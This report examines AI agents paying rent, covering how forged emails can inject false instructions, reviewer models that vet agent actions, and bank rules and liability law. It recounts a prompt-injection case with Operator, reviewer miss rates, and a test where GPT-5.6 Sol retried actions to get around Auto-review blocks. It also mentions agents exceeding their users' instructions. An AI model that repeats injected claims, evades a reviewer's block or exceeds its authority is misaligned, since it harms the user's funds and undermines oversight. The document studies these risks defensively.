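| Detail | Example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | "M. Lee. You have never paid this person before" | The agent chose the wrong person |
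| Account | The full number, next to the number in the lease | A misread digit or a substituted account |
| Amount and date | "$1,200 on Friday. No rent paid yet this month" | An extra zero or a duplicate |
| Source of the details | "Account number from an email received yesterday" | A forged change of bank details |
| Reversibility | "Instant payment. You can't cancel it" | How carefully the tenant needs to check |

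Showing all of this every month would also tire users, so it makes sense to give the most space to whatever has changed. For the tenth payment to the same account, the amount and the date may be enough. If the account number is new, the screen should show that change first, with the old number beside the new one.

The confirmation can also require information that the tenant has to look up. For a new payee, the tenant might have to type the last four digits of the account number from the lease. This takes longer than pressing "approve" but could easily be worth the effort. If one payment in a hundred is wrong, raising the catch rate from 13.6 to 80 percent would save the tenant about $8 per payment on average (0.01 × 0.664 × $1,200). The 80 percent figure is a guess, however, and the method fails if the tenant copies the digits from the same forged email that misled the agent.

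### When a misled agent writes the question

In most products the agent writes the approval request, and an agent that has accepted a false claim may repeat it there. OpenAI's report on Operator includes an example, which OpenAI presents as a prompt injection that its defences handled. The user had asked Operator to check their email. Operator replied that there was an email from the user with a link to a survey "that you requested me to complete", and asked whether to go ahead.

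Asking was much better than opening the link, but Operator presented the email's claim as fact, and the user had to work out that it was false. That would be fairly easy in this case, because people usually know whether they have emailed themselves a survey.

A forged email about rent would be harder to catch. Suppose the agent asks, "Your landlord has changed banks. Shall I send the $1,200 to the new account?" If the tenant had read the email, they might have noticed the sender's odd address or the unusual wording. The agent's summary leaves out both, and the tenant may assume the agent has already checked the email.

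To prevent this, the harness can build the confirmation from the payment itself. It can take the payee, account number and amount from the bank's review page and show them in a fixed layout that the model can't edit. The model could still add an explanation, clearly marked as its own. Building the confirmation this way is easiest when the agent pays through a dedicated payment function. When the agent clicks through a website, the harness has to find the right fields on each bank's page, and a mistake would show a wrong number on a screen that the tenant has learned to trust.

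The source of the account number is harder to show reliably. If the approval request relies on the model to report the source, a misled model may describe a number from an email as "the number in your file". Software that labels each piece of data with its origin, as in the CaMeL design, could fill in the source without relying on the model.

Even an accurate confirmation can't show the tenant who owns the account. If the account number has changed, the tenant could check it by calling the landlord at the phone number on the signed lease, and the confirmation could include this suggestion.

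### Approval in advance, within limits

The tenant could also approve the rent once for the whole lease. The permission might cover one payment a month of up to $1,200, to one account, until the lease ends in August. Software outside the model would block any payment that broke these limits.

This permission makes better use of the tenant's attention. If the effort of each monthly approval is valued at 50 cents, twelve approvals come to $6 a year. With about the same total effort, the tenant could check the account number properly once, before the agent has read any messages about the payment. Like the list of approved payees described earlier, the permission would also protect against a forged email that changes the account.

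If the tenant approved the wrong account, however, the agent would send $1,200 there every month until someone noticed. An honest landlord would probably complain after the first missed payment. The tenant also needs an easy way to cancel the permission, and it has to limit the number of payments as well as their size, since "up to $1,200 per payment" would allow ten payments in a day.

The bigger danger is that people tired of questions will approve far too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule to let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any code in a given programming language, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

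A tenant might likewise allow "all payments from my current account" to avoid questions about a $12 bill. A payment product could prevent this by accepting only permissions that name a payee, an amount, a frequency and an end date. Anthropic's Claude Code has a similar safeguard. In the mode where a model reviews its actions, Claude Code ignores users' rules broad enough to let any program run.

### A second model as the reviewer

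If users rarely read approval requests, a company can have another model answer them. Anthropic introduced such a reviewer in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). In August, auto mode became the default on several Claude Code plans, and in October Anthropic announced it would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Anthropic describes the original design as having three stages. Software first allows actions on a list of harmless ones, such as reading a file. A model then quickly decides whether to block each remaining action, and is biased towards blocking. If it decides to block an action, it reasons at length about that action before making a final decision.

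The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk the reviewing model into approving an action. It also removes the text of files and web pages, because they may contain an attacker's instructions.

The reviewer can't tell where a detail came from. If the tenant writes "pay my landlord $1,200", the reviewer has that message and the account number the agent is about to pay, but not the lease or the forged email, so it can't compare the account numbers in them. It could follow a strict rule and block payment to any account number the tenant didn't supply. Anthropic's instructions are close to this rule, since they treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one of its examples, a user says "cancel my job", the agent picks the job with the most similar name, and the reviewer blocks the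 cancellation. Under the strict rule, the tenant would get a question whenever the agent had looked up the account number itself.

In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands the testers had seen. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they rejected. Adding the human check to the automatic one would therefore have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

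The testers also tended to miss the commands that got past auto mode. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent of the commands that it blocked.

The reviewer did worse on real cases. In an earlier Anthropic test, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A reviewer of payments could make the same mistake by treating the tenant's approval of September's rent as approval to pay October's into a different account.

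The reviewer blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can also improve the reviewer in a way that no company can improve its users. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking it with invented cases. After Anthropic used some of the results to strengthen it, the share of cases it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, which also checks what dots do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. With Auto-review, the rate of unintended outcomes fell from 22.0 to 4.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 2.4 to 1.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

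With auto-review, the error rate was thus about 80 percent lower for Sol but only 25 percent lower for Astra. One likely reason is that Astra already avoids the obvious errors, so most of those left are ambiguous and hard for any reviewer to catch. Chance is another possible explanation, since OpenAI didn't give the number of tasks and the difference between 2.4 and 1.8 percent is small. The figures may also not isolate the reviewer's effect, because OpenAI used a simpler set-up for its comparisons than in its products.

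A reviewer can share weaknesses with the agent it checks. If a company trains both models in similar ways, both may misread the same page or interpret the user's authorisation too loosely. The forged email may also fool both if both read it. A reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning may accept a flawed justification, but it can also find evidence of bad intentions that the actions don't show. OpenAI runs a separate monitoring system that checks Astra's reasoning as well as its actions, while Anthropic doesn't show its reviewer the agent's words. A reviewer from another company would probably share fewer of the agent's weaknesses, though it could still misunderstand the tenant.

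An agent may also try to get around a block. In tests by OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around Auto-review's decision in 5 percent of runs, nearly always by trying something similar again. GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic's software returns to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. For bank transfers, asking after the first block would be safer, because a single successful retry could send a wrong payment.

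Used this way, the reviewer reduces the number of questions, and the tenant still decides the doubtful cases. The tenant is much more likely to answer carefully if a question appears twice a year, with the reason for the block at the top, than if one appears every day. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to working computer systems.

A reviewer is no more likely than the tenant to stop the payment to the fraudulent landlord, because the reviewer checks only whether the agent is doing what the tenant asked.

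## What protection do banks, payment systems and the law add?

A bank can block a wrong payment even when a forged email has fooled both the agent and the tenant. In October 2026, several large US banks blocked outside agents from customers' accounts. If an agent still gets in and sends the $1,200 rent to the wrong person, a US tenant who gave it the bank password will probably bear the loss. The UK and the EU require more checks before a bank transfer, and the UK also makes banks refund many scam victims.

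### What US banks did in October 2026

JPMorgan Chase announced its restrictions on 13 October, and other banks followed within days. The table combines reports from National Law Review, IBTimes UK and PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*.

| Bank | Outside agents that use the customer's login | Read-only connections |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them | Allows them through connectors such as Plaid |
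| Bank of America | Restricts them while it works out who would be liable for their payments | Allows them |
| Citi | Doesn't permit them | Allows limited access through certain providers |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them | Not established |
| Wells Fargo | Leaves the risk with the customer, and may block them | Allows them |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is developing its own |

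On 22 October, Axios reported that banks had found agents inside customers' accounts. Some agents had contacted call centres, and some seemed to have gone beyond their instructions. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* reported that in many of these cases the customers had handed over their passwords. So "unauthorised" in these reports often means that the customer had approved the access but the bank hadn't.

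Major US banks' restrictions on AI agents look more like a precaution than a response to widespread theft. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. In Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps*, Schwab's Rick Wurster said his firm blocked few agents because people "aren't using it in that way in their financial life".

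A block works only if the bank recognises the agent. American Banker's *Agentic AI shopping bots are coming* describes how BioCatch, which sells fraud detection to banks, looks for signs of software in a session, checks whether criminals are known to use that agent, and asks the customer whether they authorised it. A banking source told Reuters that banks usually spot agents that use customers' logins, though the source had an interest in making the problem look small. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey in which 52 percent of banks couldn't distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40 percent of organisations across industries. The survey was by another vendor, Darwinium, which has an interest in making the problem look large.

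### Security and deposits

Banks mainly cite security as their reason for restricting AI agents. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said in Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*, "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them." In November, the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, argued that agents shouldn't have account access yet because a prompt injection could let a fraudster empty the account. It called models' resistance to such attacks "not nearly good enough", according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*.

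Safeguards around the model have stopped such attacks in developers' tests, but a bank that sees only a valid password can't tell whether the tenant's agent has those safeguards.

Banks also have money at stake. Many customers leave cash in accounts that pay almost nothing, and banks lend it out at higher rates. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned that agents could move balances from checking accounts paying about 0.1 percent into alternatives paying 3.3 to 5 percent. On $5,000, the customer would earn $165 to $250 a year instead of $5. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

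Critics say banks want to protect these deposits. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that US lenders have themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits. Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com told The Daily Upside that the effort of moving money "keeps money sitting in cash" for banks to lend.

Banks may block outside agents both for safety and to protect their deposits. Safety alone would be a good reason to keep an agent that uses a customer's password away from the payment form. The interest in deposits will matter more once safer methods exist, because it gives banks a reason to keep the ban anyway. Whether a bank then gives outside agents limited permission to make payments would be better evidence of its motives than the current blocks are.

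David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that banks should support agents that their customers direct. He wrote that most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing logins and was "in no way" a cyberattack. He cites American Express, whose connection to Meta's Muse lets customers grant, limit and revoke access. But The Blaze (2026) also quotes him calling read-only access a sensible interim step and putting full access with the user's password in a different risk category. He agrees with the banks about much of the current situation and disagrees mostly about what access agents should eventually have.

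Banks and technology companies had a similar conflict in 2019. A startup called Cushion logged in to customers' accounts and used a chatbot to dispute fees. According to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert*, a bank threatened to block Cushion and urged it to use an approved data connection instead. Cushion's founder worried that the connection would not let it dispute fees. The approved connection was safer for passwords, but it let the bank decide what a customer's software could do.

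### Limits a bank can enforce on a transfer

A separate credential lets the bank give the agent fewer powers than the tenant's password would. The tenant signs in on the bank's own page and chooses what the agent may do. The bank then issues a token, a secret code that the agent's software presents with each request. A token might let the agent read balances and pay one landlord. The bank can record what the agent does with the token and cancel it without changing the tenant's password. Chase already lets customers choose whether a data connection lasts six months, a year or indefinitely, according to Empower's *Chase Consent Duration Changes*.

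The token has to identify the agent as well as the company behind it. FDX (2026), a standards body for sharing financial data, describes a company that sorts customers' expenses and replaces its nightly script with an AI agent. The agent uses the company's existing token, so its requests look the same to the bank, even though the agent now decides what to request and adapts as it goes. FDX describes the same change at a company whose token can also move money.

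UK and EU law lets licensed outside companies start bank transfers. The company, called a payment initiation provider, sends the payment request to the tenant's bank, and the tenant approves it with the bank. Under a UK system called variable recurring payments, a customer approves a maximum per payment and per month, and the provider can then start payments within those limits. The largest UK banks have to support this for transfers between a customer's own accounts, while payments to other people depend on commercial agreements. An agent could start transfers under these rules if its maker held a licence or worked with a company that did.

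Banks also set general payment limits. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* lets the bank limit the size, frequency and type of transfers, and vary the limits by recipient and account history. But an account-wide limit high enough for a $1,200 rent payment would also allow a transfer of that size to a thief. The bank could instead build the narrow rent permission described earlier into the agent's token. The tenant would then have to approve payments to any other account in the bank's app, on a phone that the agent can't control.

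Payee-name checks could catch many wrong account numbers. Under the UK's Confirmation of Payee, the tenant's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name on the account matches the name the payer entered. Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check for transfers in euros. If a forged email replaces M. Lee's account number with a thief's, the check will usually show a mismatch.

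However, an agent using the bank's website may click past that warning, as a person in a hurry might. It would be safer for the bank to send the warning to the tenant's phone. A thief can also get a match by writing "please pay my letting agent, J. Smith" and giving J. Smith's real account.

A US tenant can't assume that the bank will check whether the payee's name matches the account number. Wells Fargo's agreement allows it to send a transfer by account number alone, even if the account belongs to someone with a different name.

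A delay gives the tenant time to notice an error. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Wells Fargo may delay a wire that it identifies as wrong or unauthorised, but its agreement doesn't require it to look for such wires. A bank could hold only the first payment to a new payee. If the tenant's agent started that payment a few days before the rent was due, the delay would barely affect the tenant, and later payments could go immediately.

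The EU and the UK also require banks to tie the customer's approval of most online payments to the amount and the payee. For the rent, this might work as follows:

1. The agent fills in the form, and the bank sends a request to the tenant's phone: "Pay $1,200 to M. Lee, account ending 4417?"
2. The tenant compares the details with the lease and approves with a fingerprint.
3. The bank's app produces a code that is valid only for that amount and that account.
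4. If the agent or an attacker changes either one, the code no longer works.

The bank writes this request, so a misled agent can't misdescribe the payment in it. By contrast, an ordinary login code shows only that somebody had access to the tenant's phone or email when the session began. The rules have exceptions, including payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. The tenant can also approve the request without reading it.

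### Card schemes and signed mandates

A signed mandate lets the tenant approve a payment in advance and gives others a way to check that approval. Google published a standard for such mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. If the tenant's bank accepted mandates for rent, the process might look like this:

1. The tenant approves a set of terms: $1,200 a month, to the account in the lease, until August.
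2. The tenant's phone adds a digital signature, which it calculates from the terms and a secret key stored on the phone.
3. The agent sends the signed terms to the bank along with each payment request.
4. The bank checks the signature with a matching public key, then compares the payment with the terms.

If a forged email gives the agent a new account number, the payment won't match the terms the tenant signed. If the agent edits those terms, the signature will no longer match them. The signature doesn't prove that the account belongs to the landlord, so the tenant still has to check that before signing.

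Google's protocol lets users either sign for an exact order while present or sign limits in advance for a purchase made in their absence, such as two concert tickets below a certain price. Google intended the protocol for many types of payment, but the first version mainly covered cards and left full support for bank transfers until later.

The card networks Visa and Mastercard each announced a scheme in April 2025 that replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent, so the agent never handles the real number and the cardholder can limit what it spends. American Express's scheme, ACE, lets customers set spending limits and preferred merchants in its app. American Express has also extended purchase protection to transactions by agents, according to Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce*. These schemes cover card purchases, so they help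 the tenant only if the landlord takes cards.

Citi's *Agentic Commerce* argues that instant bank payments suit agents well, because an agent doesn't need the branded checkout that makes cards convenient for people. It attributes the dominance of cards partly to rewards and partly to uneven support for bank payments at checkouts. But a shopper who moves from cards to instant payments also gives up chargebacks, and an agent that picks the cheapest way to pay might give them up without telling its user.

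The controls differ in which frauds they stop and in whether they work for bank transfers.

| Control | Could it stop a forged change of account number? | Could it stop rent for a flat that doesn't exist? | Does it cover bank transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credential with a fixed payee | Yes | No | Yes, where a bank offers it, but large US banks mostly offer agents read-only access |
| Payee-name check | Usually | No, if the fraudster gives the name on the account | Yes, in the UK and the euro area |
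| Delay | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Sometimes | Yes, but it depends on the bank |
| Approval tied to amount and payee | Yes, if the tenant compares the numbers | No | Yes, in the UK and the EU |
| Signed mandate | Yes, if the tenant signed for the right account | No | Planned, but the first version centred on cards |
| Card network's agent scheme | Doesn't apply | Perhaps, through a later dispute | No |

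### The six banks' principles

On 22 September 2026, six banks published principles for purchases by AI agents. Two are American (Capital One and Bank of America), two are European (NatWest and ING), and the others are Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. The principles aim to give customers and merchants choice and control over how they pay and get paid, and to keep transactions secure, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). The banks want companies to disclose when AI takes part in a transaction, explain more about how agents make decisions, and protect customers' information better, ConsumerAffairs reports, citing Reuters.

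The banks also worry that some providers will steer customers towards payment methods with weaker safeguards. They write that when a purchase goes wrong, there is "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability", and the dispute process leaves out some of the companies involved. The same gap would matter if a tenant disputed a rent payment by saying "I never approved that account". The agent's maker probably has the best record of what the tenant approved, but a dispute between two banks may not include the maker.

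The published principles don't settle who is liable. They also concern commerce, so they apply only loosely to a private transfer to a landlord. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, notes that financial technology and payment companies were already going ahead with the technology. Bank of America began restricting agents about three weeks after it signed the principles, which is consistent with wanting liability rules before it lets agents pay.

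### Who bears the loss in the United States

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. If a thief steals the tenant's bank password, the tenant can limit the loss to $50 by reporting it within two business days of finding out, or to $500 by reporting it later. But a tenant who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement that shows it can lose everything the thief takes after those 60 days.

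A transfer is unauthorised under the regulation if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But if the consumer gave that person the means of access, such as a password, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, this exception applies even when the person exceeds the authority the consumer gave, so someone who lends a friend a debit card and PIN to withdraw $50 bears the loss if the friend withdraws $500.

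The regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A court might treat the agent as the tenant's tool, in which case the tenant made the payment. Or it might treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received the password. If the agent makes an ordinary mistake, the tenant probably bears the loss under either interpretation.

| What happens | Who probably bears the loss |
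|---|---|
| A thief steals the password from the tenant | The bank, above the limits in Regulation E |
| The agent has the password and misreads the account number | The tenant |
| A planted instruction makes the agent pay a thief | Unsettled, but the tenant is at serious risk |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's maker | Unsettled |
| The tenant has the agent pay a fraudulent landlord | The tenant |

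If a planted instruction caused the transfer, the bank would argue that the tenant gave the agent access and that the agent merely exceeded its authority. The tenant would argue that the attacker started the transfer and that nobody gave the attacker access. The tenant's argument is stronger if a thief stole the password from the agent's maker. The commentary treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who makes it got the password through fraud or robbery. But it refers to getting the password from the consumer, and here the thief got it from a company the consumer had trusted with it.

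Lawyers haven't agreed on who would win a dispute over an agent's transfer. *New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) warns that agents could greatly increase what banks owe under the regulation. Under the Act, the bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, which could be difficult if its records don't show whether the tenant, the agent or a thief made it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect court cases over agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

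Wires have weaker protection because Regulation E generally doesn't apply to them. They are governed instead by state law and the customer's agreement with the bank. A Wells Fargo customer agrees to be bound by any wire order that passes the bank's security check, "even if the Order was not authorized by you". That check can consist of a username and password, and its stated purpose is to verify who sent the order, not to find mistakes in it. Citi's wire terms make customers responsible for money sent to a wrong account number they supplied.

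### The banks' new terms

Banks have started to cover AI agents in their customer agreements. From 1 January 2027, giving an agent access to a Chase account will count as authorising everything the agent does, according to National Law Review. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November 2026. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says only that the bank *may* treat requests through an outside AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

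Citi changed its agreement in the week of 16 November. Bank of America had already adopted similar terms, and PNC and Citizens followed with changes or warnings that week. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's customers are responsible even if somebody hacks the agent, but take on no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. The difference is reasonable insofar as Citi can control its own tools, but it also gives customers a reason to choose Citi's tools over a competitor's.

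Contracts collected by Law Insider already describe any service that receives the customer's login as "your agent (not ours)" and make the customer responsible for its transactions. Those clauses dealt mainly with software that downloaded account data and rarely needed to make payments.

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so if a court decided that a theft through a hacked agent was unauthorised, Citi's clause shouldn't take away the customer's refund. The new terms probably matter more where the law already leaves the loss with the customer, or where the clause discourages a customer from filing a claim.

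Under the exception in Regulation E, if the tenant only deletes the agent's app, the bank may still treat later transfers through it as authorised. The tenant should therefore tell the bank when the agent's access ends, keep a record of the notice and change the password. National Law Review advises banks to prepare for such notices by training staff to record the agent's name and by being able to reset the customer's login.

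### The UK and the EU

In the UK, the Payment Services Regulations 2017 require banks to refund unauthorised payments, and the customer usually pays no more than the first £35. Customers can lose the refund if they act fraudulently, or if they fail to keep their login details safe, whether deliberately or through gross negligence. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50. How these rules apply when a customer gives an agent a password is unsettled. A bank could argue that the customer consented to the agent's payments, or that sharing the password was grossly negligent.

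Neither system generally refunds a customer who supplied the wrong account number, but the bank has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money. In the euro area, however, a bank that fails to carry out the required name check has to refund a payment that goes to the wrong account as a result.

The UK gives much more help to a tenant whose landlord is a fraud. Since 7 October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers up to £85,000 per claim when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer within the UK. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100, so a tenant who lost £1,200 on a flat that didn't exist would normally get at least £1,100 back. The rule excludes customers who were grossly negligent, unless they were vulnerable, and it doesn't cover ordinary disputes with a real landlord.

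This is the best protection against that fraud in any of the systems described here, because it doesn't require the agent to refuse honest rent payments. But the rule was written for cases where a person is deceived. If a forged email deceives the agent while the tenant is asleep, it is unclear whether the payment counts as a scam, an unauthorised payment or a payment to a wrong account number, and the tenant could get nearly all the money back or none of it, depending on the answer.

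EU law has no equivalent general right to a refund after a scam. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on rules that would extend refunds to customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank, but not to customers deceived by a fake landlord.

### What US regulators have yet to decide

A federal open-banking rule could determine how outside agents reach US accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised the rule in October 2024, but a court blocked its enforcement. The bureau is now reconsidering it, including who counts as a consumer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access. Depending on what it decides, agent makers could gain a right to a data connection, or banks could set the price.

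In November 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for assistant secretary of the Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made an unauthorised transfer. She took no position, FedScoop reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build, which suggests that the agent's maker should be responsible. But none of the banks' new terms can give the tenant a claim against that company.

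The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, released an AI framework for its examiners in November. It covers how banks use AI themselves and creates no new requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). It therefore doesn't determine what a bank owes a customer whose own AI agent makes a mistake.

New York may act sooner. Hill (2026) reports in *NY Probes Risks Of Agentic AI Use In Consumer Finance* that the state's top banking regulator opened an inquiry on 3 December into how companies use AI agents in consumer finance and what controls they have. The regulator also signalled that new safeguards might follow.
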